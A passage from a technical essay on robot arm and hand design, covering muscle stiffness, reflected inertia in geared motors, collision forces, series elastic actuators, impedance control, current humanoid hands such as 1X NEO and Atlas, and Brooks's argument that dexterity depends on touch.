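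The elbow figures are less certain. The healthy group had seven people, and the average of 150 is about five times what earlier studies reported. Anguelova and colleagues attribute most of the difference to method. Earlier researchers shook the arm continuously, which reduces short-range stiffness, and some used a different posture.

The last row comes from five adults with a nerve injury from birth. After such an injury, some nerves grow back to the wrong muscles, so the triceps contracts when the person means to use only the biceps. Their elbows were stiffer than healthy people's during effort, but not detectably stiffer at rest. This supports the idea that the extra stiffness came from opposing muscles contracting together and not from damaged joints.

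Stiffness also rises when a person pushes harder. In Milner and colleagues' data, each extra newton-metre of torque from the muscles that bend the wrist added about 1.7 N·m per radian of stiffness. *The Separate Identification of Intrinsic and Reflexive Joint Impedance* (ter Welle, 2024) found in an elbow experiment with 16 people that stiffness, damping and reflex strength all increased as the biceps worked harder. *Endpoint stiffness magnitude increases linearly with a stronger power grasp* reports a similar effect for grip. The human arm therefore has trouble being strong and soft at once. Someone who grips a plug tightly and shoves it toward a socket, for example, loses some of the sideways give that helps the pins line up with their holes.

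People can partly control the directions in which their arms are stiff. In *Multijoint Muscle Regulation Mechanisms Examined by Measured Human Arm Stiffness*, Osu and Gomi (1999) nudged four people's hands 6 to 8 mm in eight directions. The stiffness of the shoulder and elbow rose roughly in line with muscle activity. When people held still, they could change the pattern of stiff and soft directions only within limits. The same group had earlier found much larger changes while people moved a handle along a fixed line.

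The nervous system sets much of this stiffness ahead of time. In *Tuning of task-relevant stiffness in multiple directions*, people tensed opposing wrist muscles before a movement began, by an amount that closely matched the stiffness the task required. Hogan (1984), in *Adaptive control of mechanical impedance by coactivation of antagonist muscles*, argues that the nervous system may choose a limb's impedance to control how the hand and a held object behave together. Stronger reflexes would also stiffen the arm, but their delay could cause oscillation. Tensing opposing muscles avoids the delay, but the muscles burn energy while they pull against each other.

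### Why a geared motor feels heavy

Electric motors produce little torque for their weight but can spin fast, so robot designers use gears to trade speed for torque. The trade has a side effect. Suppose the gear ratio is N, so the rotor turns N times for each turn of the joint. To accelerate the joint at a rate α, something has to accelerate the rotor at Nα. If the rotor's inertia is J, that takes a torque of JNα at the rotor. Anyone pushing on the limb works through the gearbox in reverse and needs N times as much torque to produce the same effect:

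τ = N × JNα = N²Jα

The joint therefore behaves as if it had an extra inertia of N²J, its reflected inertia.

A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kg·m², about that of a 56-gram metal ring 6 cm across, feels like 0.5 kg·m² behind a 100:1 gearbox but only 0.0018 kg·m², almost 280 times less, behind a 6:1 gearbox.

By a rough calculation, a 1.2 kg human forearm and a 0.45 kg hand have a combined inertia of about 0.07 kg·m² around the elbow. Ter Welle's estimates from real arms were 0.155 and 0.173 kg·m², although these may include the support that held the arm. By any of these estimates, the small rotor behind the 100:1 gearbox is several times harder to accelerate than a person's forearm and hand.

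Backdrivability, or how easily an outside force can turn a joint against its motor, depends on reflected inertia and friction. Friction determines how hard someone must push to start the joint moving, and it can also hide light contact from the controller. The gearing multiplies friction in the motor's bearings N-fold at the joint, and the gear teeth add more. A joint with low friction can still feel heavy in a collision, because inertia determines how hard it is to stop.

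### A collision, step by step

Consider a robot forearm that hits a fixed object. If the contact acts like a spring of stiffness k, the arm stops when the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy. For an arm of effective mass m moving at speed v, the greatest compression x satisfies

½mv² = ½kx²

The peak force is kx, which gives

F = v√(km)

The effective mass is the robot's inertia expressed as an equivalent mass at the point of contact. An inertia J at a joint is equivalent to a mass of J/r² at a distance r from the joint. At 0.3 m, the rotor behind the 100:1 gearbox adds 0.5/0.09, or about 5.6 kg. If the link has an effective mass of 1.5 kg, the total is 7.1 kg.

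The table gives the peak force at 0.5 metres per second, a moderate speed for a reaching arm. The spring in the third and fifth rows sits between the gearbox and the link, and is soft enough to let the link stop while the rotor keeps turning.

| Arm | Contact stiffness | Effective mass | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 gearbox | 50,000 N/m | 7.1 kg | 297 N |
| 100:1 gearbox with padding | 5,000 N/m | 7.1 kg | 94 N |
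| 100:1 gearbox with spring | 50,000 N/m | 1.5 kg | 137 N |
| 6:1 gearbox | 50,000 N/m | 1.5 kg | 138 N |
| 100:1 gearbox with spring and padding | 5,000 N/m | 1.5 kg | 43 N |
| Human forearm and hand | 50,000 N/m | 0.8 kg | 99 N |

Most of the danger in the first row comes from the rotor. At impact, it is spinning at about 1,600 revolutions per minute and carries 0.69 joules of kinetic energy, while the link carries 0.19 joules.

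In this example, padding alone reduces the force more than the spring alone does. Padding cuts the contact stiffness tenfold, while the spring cuts the effective mass less than fivefold, and the force depends on stiffness and mass in the same way. But padding needs room to compress. It would have to compress by 19 mm to stop the heavy arm, but only 9 mm to stop the arm with a spring. People benefit from both soft flesh and muscles that yield.

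The rotor still has energy after the link stops, so it keeps winding up the spring, which gives the object a second, slower push. With a spring of 34 N·m per radian and the motor switched off, this push peaks at about 23 newtons, roughly 190 milliseconds after contact. A controller running 1,000 times a second has about 190 cycles to stop the motor before then. In the first row of the table, the force reaches its full 297 newtons after 19 milliseconds.

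### How a series elastic actuator works

A series elastic actuator deliberately puts the spring in that position. Engineers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory described the design in 1995, when the usual advice was to connect motor and limb as stiffly as possible, which makes position control faster and more accurate. They argued that robots meant for everyday physical tasks should give up some of that accuracy. They designed the actuator for a small planetary rover and for the arms of Cog, the humanoid that Brooks and colleagues were building at MIT.

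The motor and gearbox turn one end of the spring, and the limb is attached to the other. The torque on the limb is

τ = k(θ_motor − θ_limb)

where k is now the stiffness of the spring, θ_motor is the angle of the gearbox's output shaft and θ_limb is the angle of the limb. The robot can therefore measure torque by measuring how far the spring has twisted. The first version had a steel spring with a stiffness of 34 N·m per radian, close to that of a tensed human wrist, and strain gauges to measure the twist. A torque of 3.4 N·m twists such a spring by about 6°.

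The spring also turns force control into position control, which gearboxes handle much better. With this spring, an error of 0.1° at the motor changes the torque by only 0.06 N·m. Gearbox friction matters less too. It can stop the motor from reaching the right angle at first, but the controller measures the torque from the spring's twist and drives the motor harder until the torque is right.

The control loop in the MIT prototype ran 1,000 times a second. In each cycle, it compared the measured torque with the desired torque and calculated a correction from three things: the present error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error was changing. The design also included a prediction of how much motor torque the next movement would need, so that the correction had less work to do. The prediction follows from the motion of the rotor:

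τ_motor = τ + (J/k)τ″ + Jθ″_limb

Here τ_motor is the motor's torque after the gearbox, J is the reflected inertia, and the double marks mean how fast a quantity's rate of change is changing, which for position is acceleration. The first term is the torque that reaches the limb. The second, the only one due to the spring, is the torque needed to accelerate the rotor to wind or unwind the spring. The third is the torque needed to accelerate the rotor along with the limb.

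Besides measuring force and softening collisions, the spring protects the robot's gears. In a light actuator, the strength of the gear teeth often limits how much torque the joint can handle, and a shock can break the teeth. The spring spreads the shock over a longer time, which lowers the peak load on the teeth.

The spring can also store energy. A spring of stiffness k under torque τ holds τ²/2k joules, so the MIT spring would hold about 1.5 joules at 10 N·m, enough to lift a kilogram by 15 cm. Storing energy is most useful in legs, where a spring can absorb energy on landing and return it in the next step. An arm that picks up objects of different weights at irregular times has fewer chances to reuse the energy.

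### What the spring costs

The main cost is slower changes in force. To raise the torque, the motor must first wind up the spring, and to do so quickly it must accelerate its own rotor. If the limb is fixed and the torque goes up and down f times a second, the equation above becomes

τ_motor = τ(1 − f²/f₀²)

where f₀ is the frequency at which the rotor naturally bounces on the spring. For the MIT prototype, which had a reflected inertia of 0.02 kg·m², f₀ was about 7 Hz. Below that frequency, the spring's bounce helps the motor. Well above it, the demands rise steeply. At 20 Hz, the motor must produce about eight times as much torque as it delivers to the limb.

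The MIT engineers tested the prototype by having a second motor move the output shaft while they commanded the actuator to deliver a set torque. At 2 Hz, errors were low for nearly every kind of resistance it imitated. At 15 Hz, they had to cut the torque from 1.57 to 0.37 N·m because the motors could not move far enough. At that frequency, the actuator worked well only when imitating a spring or a damper, and errors were smallest at a stiffness close to that of its own spring, because the motor hardly had to move. The test avoided torques near zero, where play between the gear teeth would have added errors, so the results probably overstate how well the design handles very light touch.

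A stiffer spring raises f₀ and makes the actuator faster, but it also transmits more shock and measures force less precisely. The MIT engineers suggested pairing a slow, strong actuator with a fast, weak one on the same joint, much as a loudspeaker uses one cone for low notes and another for high ones, though this requires a second motor.

Slow force control is less of a problem for robot arms than for running robots, whose feet must produce large forces within a fraction of a second of landing. People do skilled manual work with muscles that are also slow. The force in a wrist muscle peaks about 60 milliseconds after a nerve signal arrives, and ter Welle's model assumes that muscles respond poorly to commands that change faster than about 5 times a second. People can work within that limit because much of the fast response comes from the mechanical properties of muscle and does not depend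 on new commands.

A second drawback is that a heavy limb on a soft spring oscillates after the motor stops, which makes it hard to place the hand exactly. According to Mehta and Losey (2025), in *Combining Performance and Passivity in Linear Control of Series Elastic Actuators*, this trade-off between safety in collisions and accuracy recurs throughout research on these actuators.

### Why the spring limits the stiffness a robot can imitate

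A robot with a soft spring can make its limb feel stiffer by having the motor push back harder whenever the limb moves. In the usual design, a sensor measures the limb's position and the motor applies a torque proportional to the position error. The limb then feels as stiff as the controller's setting, k_c, during slow movements, but as stiff as the physical spring, k, during very fast ones, because the motor cannot keep up.

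Mehta and Losey analyze when this arrangement is passive, meaning that it never gives back more energy than it receives. A passive robot stays stable in contact with any object that is also passive, such as a table or a wall. With a plain spring and a controller of this kind, the robot is passive only if

k_c ≤ k

Because the motor lags, repeated contact can make the limb vibrate if the controller is set to a stiffness higher than the spring's. When someone pushes the limb aside, the motor has not yet wound up the spring, so the limb resists too weakly. When the limb returns, the spring is still wound up, so the limb pushes too hard. It therefore returns more energy than it took in, and the excess can build up with each contact. If the controller is set to a stiffness lower than the spring's, the same lag makes the limb resist more on the way out than it pushes on the way back, so it absorbs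 energy and the motion dies down.

Passivity is a strict test, because a robot that fails it may still be stable against many objects. But the robot's designer cannot guarantee stability against an object the robot has never touched, and general-purpose robots usually have to handle such objects.

Because of this limit, a spring of 34 N·m per radian gives a stiffness of at most about 0.4 newtons per millimetre at 0.3 m from the joint. A sideways load of 5 newtons would move the hand by 13 mm, far too much for driving a screw. Reaching 10 newtons per millimetre at the same distance would take a spring of 900 N·m per radian, but the stiffer spring makes force measurement coarser. If the robot measures the spring's twist in steps of 0.022°, the resolution of a 14-bit encoder, each step corresponds to 0.04 newtons at the hand with the soft spring and 1.2 newtons with the stiff one, which is several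 times the force a person uses to hold a very light object.

Mehta and Losey tried other mechanical layouts and found that most did not help. A second spring between the limb and a fixed frame raises the limit, but only by its own stiffness. A damper between the limb and the frame makes the conditions stricter. Moving the controller's position sensor from the limb to the motor side of the spring did help, because the motor can then hold its position with much higher settings while the joint remains passive. They also added a damper alongside the spring to reduce swinging. In simulations and real tests, this combination followed its intended path accurately and still felt soft to a person who pushed on it.

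This arrangement does not let a soft joint become stiff, however. If the motor holds its position with a stiffness k_a, the limb feels two springs in a row, with a combined stiffness of

1/(1/k + 1/k_a)

The joint's stiffness is always less than the spring's stiffness, k. The robot measures its motor's position, but a steady load still pushes the limb away from the target by the full stretch of the spring. The design suits a robot that moves its limbs through open air near people better than one that has to hold a drill.

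### Joints with adjustable springs

A muscle pair avoids this choice because tensing it changes its actual stiffness. Some engineers have built joints that do the same, with a second motor that adjusts the spring.

One method copies the biceps and triceps directly. Two motors pull on a joint from opposite sides, each through its own spring, and tightening both should stiffen the joint. With ordinary springs, it does not. If each spring has stiffness k and starts out stretched by x₀, moving the joint by q gives a net force of

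k(x₀ + q) − k(x₀ − q) = 2kq

The starting stretch x₀ has dropped out, so tightening the springs makes no difference. The springs have to become stiffer as they stretch. If the force in each is ax², the net force is

a(x₀ + q)² − a(x₀ − q)² = 4ax₀q

The stiffness is now 4ax₀, so it doubles when the starting stretch doubles. Muscle naturally has the necessary property of getting stiffer as it pulls harder, because more cross-bridges are then attached.

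These joints can be soft for reaching and stiff for using a tool, and once the second motor has set the stiffness, it acts without delay. But they need two motors each, so a human-like arm with seven of them would need fourteen. Mehta and Losey also point out that the controller has to change the stiffness, so the change comes too late if the robot hits something unexpectedly. People also have to tense their muscles before a disturbance to benefit from the extra stiffness, but they can usually guess what is coming. A robot with adjustable joints needs software that can predict disturbances in the same way.

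### Making a motor imitate a spring

The cheapest alternative leaves the mechanics alone. In 1985, Hogan proposed a method called impedance control, in which the robot controls neither position nor force alone, but the relationship between them. For one joint, the motor's torque is

τ = K(θ₀ − θ) − Bω

where θ₀ is the target angle, θ is the measured angle, ω is the joint's speed, and K and B are the stiffness and damping the programmer has chosen. If nothing touches the arm, it settles close to its target. If something holds it back, it pushes with a force that grows with the distance from the target.

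The method also works for the whole hand. The controller calculates the force the hand should apply in each direction and converts it into torques at the joints. A programmer could give the hand a stiffness of 5 newtons per millimetre in the direction of a socket and 0.3 newtons per millimetre sideways. A plug that is 2 mm off target would then press sideways with only 0.6 newtons. A good robot can control stiffness by direction better than a person, whose arm becomes stiffer as it pushes harder and who has limited control over which directions are soft.

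Software cannot cancel the effect of the rotor's inertia in a sudden collision. In the earlier example, the joint is turning at 1.7 radians per second on impact. To stop the rotor behind the 100:1 gearbox within 10 milliseconds, the motor would need to supply an extra 83 N·m of torque at the joint, and the controller would first have to detect the contact. Measuring force lets the controller cancel some of the inertia's effect during slower movements, but delay in the control loop limits how much it can cancel before the joint becomes unstable.

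Friction also limits impedance control, because the controller can't respond to a push too light to turn the joint. The method therefore works best on a joint that an outside force can already move easily.

### Using less gearing

A quasi-direct drive joint combines a strong, usually wide and flat motor with a low gear ratio, often between about 6:1 and 10:1. A true direct drive has no gears, but its motors are too heavy for most mobile robots. MIT's Cheetah robots, which run and jump on four legs, made quasi-direct drives well known.

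With a 6:1 gearbox, stopping the rotor in 10 milliseconds takes only 0.3 N·m instead of 83 N·m. In the collision example, the peak force without a spring is almost the same as with a series spring. The joint can also change its force quickly because the motor doesn't have to deflect a spring first. Motor current also indicates the load reasonably well, so the robot may not need a torque sensor.

A motor with a lower gear ratio has to produce more torque. To hold 30 N·m at the joint, a motor with an ideal 100:1 gearbox has to produce 0.3 N·m, while one with a 6:1 gearbox has to produce 5 N·m. The heat in the windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, so the same motor would produce about 280 times as much heat with the 6:1 gearbox and, in practice, would burn out.

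Designers therefore use a larger motor, which gives up some of the benefit. If the larger rotor has ten times the inertia, its reflected inertia is 0.018 kg·m² and the peak collision force rises from 138 to 146 newtons, still less than half the force with the 100:1 gearbox. The extra weight and heat are bigger problems, especially in an arm, where each motor has to carry the motors beyond it. A low-geared arm also heats up while holding a heavy box still, because its motors have to keep producing torque even though they do no mechanical work. Human muscles, too, use energy and produce heat when they hold a load still.

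Legs benefit most from low gearing because they take a shock with every step. Animats, an anonymous Hacker News commenter who reports working on legged robots in the 1990s, says a leg must survive these shocks by passing them to the motor's magnetic field. The commenter quotes an old sales line for electric locomotives, "you cannot strip the teeth of a magnetic field". The reasoning is sound, although the small gearbox still has teeth that can break.

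### What humanoids use now

NASA built the humanoid Valkyrie for the 2013 DARPA Robotics Challenge, in which robots performed disaster-response tasks in places their programmers could not fully predict. Valkyrie's designers chose series elastic actuators to protect both the robot and the objects around it in unexpected collisions.

Many newer humanoids have no deliberate spring in most joints. Unitree's robots use planetary gearboxes with ratios well below 100:1. By contrast, the Optimus design Tesla presented in 2022 used high-ratio gears in the rotating joints, screw mechanisms that push and pull like pistons in others, and sensors to measure torque or force. High ratios let small motors lift heavy loads, but they also increase reflected inertia, so such a robot depends on force sensing, slow movement and padding to make contact gently.

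Manufacturers seldom explain publicly why they left a part out, so the reasons for dropping the spring are partly inferred. Better motors are probably the main reason. The commenter Animats credits the drone industry with making powerful motors and their controllers small and cheap, which made low gearing practical in robots that once needed a large gearbox and a spring to soften it. Animats also describes the series elastic actuator as a race between the spring compressing and the motor starting up. This fits a hard landing, in which a soft spring can reach the end of its travel before a slow motor has moved.

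Torque sensors replaced the spring for another purpose, measuring force. They work on the same principle as a series elastic actuator but use a metal part hundreds of times stiffer than the spring, so they don't make the arm swing. However, they do almost nothing to soften a collision.

Training methods may have contributed too. Engineers now train many walking policies in simulation, and a joint with a soft spring is harder to simulate than a rigid one because the motor and the limb can be at different angles. The spring also adds stiffness and damping values that the simulator needs for each joint, and errors in these values can make a policy fail on the real robot.

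These reasons apply more strongly to walking than to handling objects. An arm that works near people moves more slowly than a running leg, is hampered more by the weight of its motors, and hits things unexpectedly. Low gearing suits it if the loads are light. If it has to lift heavy objects with small motors, a spring behind a large gearbox still lets the arm give way before the controller detects the contact, which neither a torque sensor nor faster software can do. Fingers need to give way like this too, but they have far less room for a motor, a gearbox or a spring.

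## Why robot hands are weak, fragile or expensive

Human fingers contain no muscles. The muscles that close a fist lie mostly in the forearm and pull on the finger bones through long tendons. About twenty small muscles in the palm spread the fingers and help position the thumb. This arrangement keeps the fingers slim and leaves room for strong muscles, so a healthy young adult can squeeze with roughly 300 to 500 newtons.

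A robot designer has to use electric motors to provide strength and movement similar to a human hand's in a similar space. Motors in the fingers have to be small, which makes them weak. Motors in the forearm can be larger, but they need artificial tendons, which rub, stretch and wear. The designer can also leave out some joints and accept a less capable hand.

### Motors in the fingers

A motor loses torque faster than it loses size. Its torque comes from the magnetic force on its windings, which acts at some distance from the axis. For a motor of size L with magnetic field B and current density J, the force is proportional to BJL³ and the torque to BJL⁴. Heat limits the current. The windings produce heat in proportion to J²L³, while the surface sheds it in proportion to L², so the highest safe J is proportional to 1/√L. The torque a motor can sustain is therefore

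T ∝ L^3.5

Halving every dimension cuts the volume eightfold but the torque about elevenfold.

Gears can make up for the lost torque. But, as in an arm, a high gear ratio makes a finger slower, harder to push back and less sensitive to contact. *NEO's Hands* (2026), 1X's account of the hands on its household humanoid, puts common gear ratios in robot hands at 100:1 to 200:1.

Heat is a particular problem when a hand carries something for a long time, unless its gears lock so the motors can switch off. Soft rubber skin over the fingers traps more of the heat because rubber conducts it poorly.

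### Motors in the forearm

Putting a hand's motors in the forearm takes a lot of room. The forearm of NASA's Robonaut 2, a humanoid built to use astronauts' tools, is 127 mm across at its widest, noticeably thicker than most people's. It holds sixteen motors for the fingers and two for the wrist, although the hand has only twelve independent movements. A tendon can pull but not push, so something else has to move the finger back, and using a second tendon for this often requires more motor capacity. Each straight finger can push with about 22 newtons at the tip, and the tip can move at more than 200 mm per second.

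Tendons also lose force wherever they bend around a guide. If a tendon turns through a total angle φ (in radians) and its coefficient of friction is μ, the tension that reaches the finger is

T_finger = T_motor × e^(−μφ)

If the friction coefficient μ is 0.1 and the tendon's bends add up to 180°, 73% of the motor's tension reaches the finger. When an object pushes the finger back, friction acts the other way, and the tension at the finger can reach 137% of the motor's tension before the tendon slides. A controller that measures only motor current therefore cannot distinguish a light grip from one almost twice as strong. Human tendons slide through fluid-filled sheaths, which keep this friction low.

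Tendon stretch causes position errors. If a 30 cm tendon stretches by 1%, it gets 3 mm longer, which turns a joint with a pulley radius of 10 mm by 17°. Sensors at the joint can detect the error, but they need space and wiring in the finger. Bending the wrist can also cause problems by changing the length of every tendon path that crosses it.

Despite these drawbacks, Tesla has moved the hand motors of its Optimus humanoid into the forearm for the third generation, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. The hand Tesla presented in 2022 had six motors for eleven joints. Controlling more joints separately takes more motors, and the palm soon runs out of space for them, which would explain the move. The redesign is better evidence of what Tesla found difficult than press reports of other trouble with Optimus hands, many of which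 rely on unnamed sources.

### How recent hands compare

Boston Dynamics introduced a new hand for its Atlas humanoid in October 2026. The hand's layout is the opposite of 1X's and Tesla's. The Atlas figures in the table come from *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* (Фокин, 2026) and *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида* (Губайловский). The NEO figures are 1X's own.

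| Hand | Fingers, including thumb | Independent movements | Where most of the muscles or motors are | Strength | Tested life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | About 27, including the wrist | Forearm | 300–500 N squeeze, 70–100 N key pinch | Decades, with self-repair |
| 1X NEO (2026) | 5 | 22, plus 3 at the wrist | Forearm | Up to 45 N at the fingertip | Wrist: over 2 million cycles |
| Atlas (2026) | 4 | 13 | Finger joints | Bears over 45 kg | — |
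| Earlier Atlas gripper | 3 | 7 | — | — | — |
| Robonaut 2 | 5 | 12, plus 2 at the wrist | Forearm | 22 N at the fingertip, 9 kg load | — |

The strength figures measure different abilities. A hand can hold a heavy load by hooking its fingers under a handle, even if it cannot squeeze hard, so the Atlas figure does not show that Atlas has a stronger grip than NEO.

1X states that its hands match or exceed human performance in fine manipulation, and its chief executive says they do so in every dimension that matters. Judging by 1X's torque figures, though, a NEO hand probably still pinches less strongly than a person's. The base of the thumb produces at most 3.5 N·m, so the thumb can press on an object 8 to 11 cm from that joint with 32 to 44 newtons, about half the force of an adult's key pinch. The knuckles produce at most 2.6 N·m, which gives 29 newtons at the tip of a straight 9 cm finger.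 To reach 45 newtons, the finger has to curl so that the contact is about 6 cm from the knuckle.

These are also peak torques. 1X says the forearm motors run cool enough for continuous use, but it doesn't say how much force the hand can sustain. A hand that can hold its peak torque for only a few seconds might hold half that torque much longer, because its motors would produce a quarter of the heat.

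NEO's wrist can produce 17.75 N·m of torque, enough to support 18 kg at a distance of 10 cm. Because the motors are in the forearm, 1X can make them large enough to use gear ratios of only about 5:1 to 15:1. This low gearing lets the fingers give way when something hits them, and makes contact forces that a 100:1 gearbox would hide measurable at the motors. 1X's videos show the hand yielding to a hammer blow and a closing drawer. The company also reports a positioning accuracy of 0.2 mm, but doesn't state the load. At the tip of a 9 cm finger, 0.2 mm corresponds to about 0.02 mm of tendon movement on a 10 mm pulley, so the controller must compensate very accurately for tendon stretch.

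In its videos, NEO screws in light bulbs, picks up coins and zips a jacket. 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, cites a report in WIRED that engineers had programmed some of the actions in advance or controlled the robot remotely. This matters more for judging the robot's AI than for judging the hand, since a remote operator can only do what the joints and motors allow. Short videos cannot establish how often the hand fails at these jobs, or how many times it can do them before it breaks.

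### What Boston Dynamics gave up

*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, October 2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum article about the new hand. Alberto Rodriguez, Boston Dynamics' director of robot behavior, told the magazine that hands are "a ruthless design trade-off" and that many current designs sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture. The article was harsher, concluding that packing everything into the shape of a human hand makes a hand very fragile or very expensive, and probably both, so such hands suit only research and demonstrations for now.

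In Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*, the mechanical engineer Karl Price explains the priorities for the company's earlier three-finger gripper. He praises the human hand for its dexterity, touch, slim shape and force relative to its volume, but says it is difficult to get all of that into a hand that can also lift heavy car parts and stay intact when the robot hits a table or falls on it. Using three fingers kept the number of possible failures low. heise online's *Three-finger gripper* adds that a swivelling thumb let the design cover much of the range of a five-finger hand.

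The engineers gave the new hand one more finger and six more independent movements. The thumb has four and each of the other fingers has three. According to Фокин, Atlas can now turn an object within its hand, catch one that is slipping, and hold a drill while pressing its button. A gripper with seven movements has much more trouble with the drill, because some fingers have to hold the tool steady while another moves independently.

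To decide whether the robot hand needed a little finger, staff strapped their own to their ring fingers for a day and noted what they could no longer do. The engineers decided that a fifth finger was not worth three more motors and left it out. The test was cheap and sensible, but it may not reveal much about jobs those employees never do, and a strapped little finger still adds some strength to the ring finger.

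If each motor has a 98% chance of surviving a year of work, and failures are independent, the chance that every motor survives is 0.98 raised to the number of motors. A hand with three motors is therefore more likely to get through the year without a motor failure than a hand with more.

| Motors | Chance that none fails in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 13 | 77% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 22 | 64% |

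A robot with two 13-motor hands would have a 59% chance of going a year without a motor failure. Designers can improve these odds with better motors, but each added joint is still another part that can fail.

Boston Dynamics also made the Atlas hand slightly larger than an average person's, which leaves room for motors in the joints but makes it harder to reach into tight spaces. Губайловский reports that earlier versions could lift more than they needed to, so the engineers reduced grip force slightly to make control easier. A 10% cut in torque would also reduce heat in the motors by 19%.

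In return, the hand has no tendons from the forearm and no fragile cables through its joints. All thirteen motor units are identical, so a factory can make one part in large numbers and a repair shop can stock one spare. The fingers also spread wider than a person's. The hand still has touch sensors on the palm and fingertips. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) describes it as capable of using drills and grinders.

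The best number of fingers probably depends on the job. Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that Figure, which makes the five-finger Figure 03 humanoid, believes robots in homes need more than the three fingers that may be enough in a factory. A factory can choose tools and parts to suit the robot, but homes contain scissors, spray bottles and small buttons made for human hands.

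### Wear and repair

A robot hand touches things all day, so durability matters as much as strength. 1X reports that its wrist joints have lasted well beyond 2 million cycles under high loads, and that complete fingers have gone through "millions of test cycles". The wrist result is more informative because it includes a specific number, although 1X does not specify the load.

A robot that bends its wrist once every five seconds makes 1.44 million movements in a 2,000-hour working year, so it would reach two million cycles in about 17 months, or in less than four months at one movement a second. The joints lasted longer than two million cycles in the test, so these times are minimums for the wrist, but they do not apply to the skin or the finger tendons. Real work also brings grit, sharp edges and accidental blows that a test bench may not reproduce.

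A person who bent their wrist once every five seconds at work would do so about 58 million times in a 40-year career. Repetitive work can wear out the human body too, inflaming tendons and injuring nerves. But the body can repair itself, while robot parts only get weaker until someone replaces them. The outer layer of skin replaces itself in roughly a month, damaged tendons can heal over several months, and muscles get stronger with moderate use.

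Ease of repair can therefore partly make up for a short life. On the Atlas hand, a technician can swap the motor unit in a joint. Replacing a worn tendon usually means threading a new one along its whole path, setting its tension and recalibrating the finger. 1X says it considered ease of servicing, but it has not published how long a tendon lasts or how long a replacement takes. It has sealed its hand against water, which should keep out much of the dirt that speeds up wear.

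Mass production could lower the price of complex hands even if it doesn't make them last longer. 1X has made hundreds of its hands and says it will have the capacity to make 10,000 in 2026, enough for 5,000 robots. 钟 gives a price of about $20,000 for the whole robot, less than half the $50,000 listed for the SharpaWave hand. Companies may sell early robots at a loss, so the hands' manufacturing cost can't be inferred from this price. But the price does suggest that research hands are expensive partly because they are made in small numbers.

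### Why simple grippers still do most of the paid work

Most commercial robots that handle objects use two-finger grippers or suction cups. Brooks dates the parallel-jaw gripper, whose two fingers move straight together and apart, to the mid-1960s. It has lasted because it avoids most of the packing problem. One motor can move both fingers, and there is room behind them for a strong one. If the motor drives the fingers through a screw that force on the fingers cannot turn, the gripper can hold an object for hours with the power off and produce no heat. An engineer can also shape the jaws to fit a particular part, so that closing them aligns the part, which a person would do by feel.

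A suction cup is simpler still. Its greatest holding force is

F = ΔP × A

where ΔP is the difference between the air pressure outside and inside the cup, and A is the area it covers. A cup 50 mm across with a pressure difference of 60,000 pascals can hold 118 newtons, the weight of 12 kg. With a safety factor of three, it can lift a 4 kg box from above, without needing space around the sides for fingers. The part that wears is a cheap piece of rubber. Suction works badly on porous, wrinkled or very uneven surfaces, but warehouses handle enormous numbers of boxes and sealed packages that suit it.

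The disadvantage of these grippers is that someone has to adapt them to the work. Brooks argues that a hand needing little customization would significantly affect the use of robots in factories, warehouses and homes. It would have to grasp millions of differently shaped objects quickly and last for millions of cycles. He also notes that a good robot hand is hard to define mathematically, which makes progress harder to organize than in a field with a clearly defined problem. Rob Knight, who has worked on robot hands for two decades, calls them "a game you can never fully complete" in Humanoid Guide's *Interview with Rob Knight*.

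For a business with one repeated job, adapting the gripper is often better value, because the business pays an engineer once to design jaws that can then handle thousands of identical parts. A complex hand becomes more attractive when the robot has to switch between many jobs, although a robot can also switch grippers automatically if the jobs are known in advance.

A two-finger gripper can do more than pick, place and push blindly, which 1X argues is its limit. Hou and colleagues' robot inserted a plug using only a two-finger gripper with touch sensors, although it started with the plug already in its grip. Picking up the plug from a cluttered floor and turning it the right way round would have been much harder with two fingers that can only open and close.

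## How much work can be done with little or no touch

Grippers without touch sensors are cheap and durable, so touch sensors are worth their cost only for jobs that these grippers cannot do well. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that these jobs include most of what people do with their hands. Since then, robots that rely on cameras alone have done many household tasks that seemed to require touch, though they often fail. In most controlled experiments, adding touch sensing makes the same robot succeed more often.

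### Brooks's argument

Brooks was responding to Figure and Tesla, which planned to train their humanoids on videos of people doing chores. The plan follows a pattern that has worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each of these fields, engineers stopped writing detailed rules, collected a huge amount of data and let a neural network learn the task from examples. Brooks thinks the pattern will not carry over to manual work, for these reasons:

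1. Learning succeeded in all three fields because engineers had built a front end, a stage that puts the raw signal into a useful form before the network learns from it.
2. Engineers could build these front ends because people had already worked out how to record sound, pictures and language and convey them to someone far away.
3. Nobody has done the same for touch. People cannot record a touch, store it and replay it to someone else.
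4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. Videos of people's hands therefore leave out information that a robot needs, and collecting more videos will not supply it.

The front end for speech typically boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who had to find out which parts of the signal a listener needs in order to fit more calls onto a wire. Image networks apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so they recognize a cat equally well anywhere in it. That design goes back to studies of the visual system in cats and monkeys. Language models split text into about 50,000 word fragments and turn each into a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that reflects how people use that fragment.

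Brooks also doubts that a policy is the right thing for robots to learn. A policy maps the current sensor readings to a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

The conclusion depends most on the claim that dexterity requires touch. Brooks supports this with evidence about people, but a robot might get the information that touch provides from another source, such as a camera beside its fingers.

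### People with little or no feeling in their hands

Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Johansson's laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box and cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table. She then straightens the matches in the box, grasps one and fumbles to turn it the right way round before lighting it.

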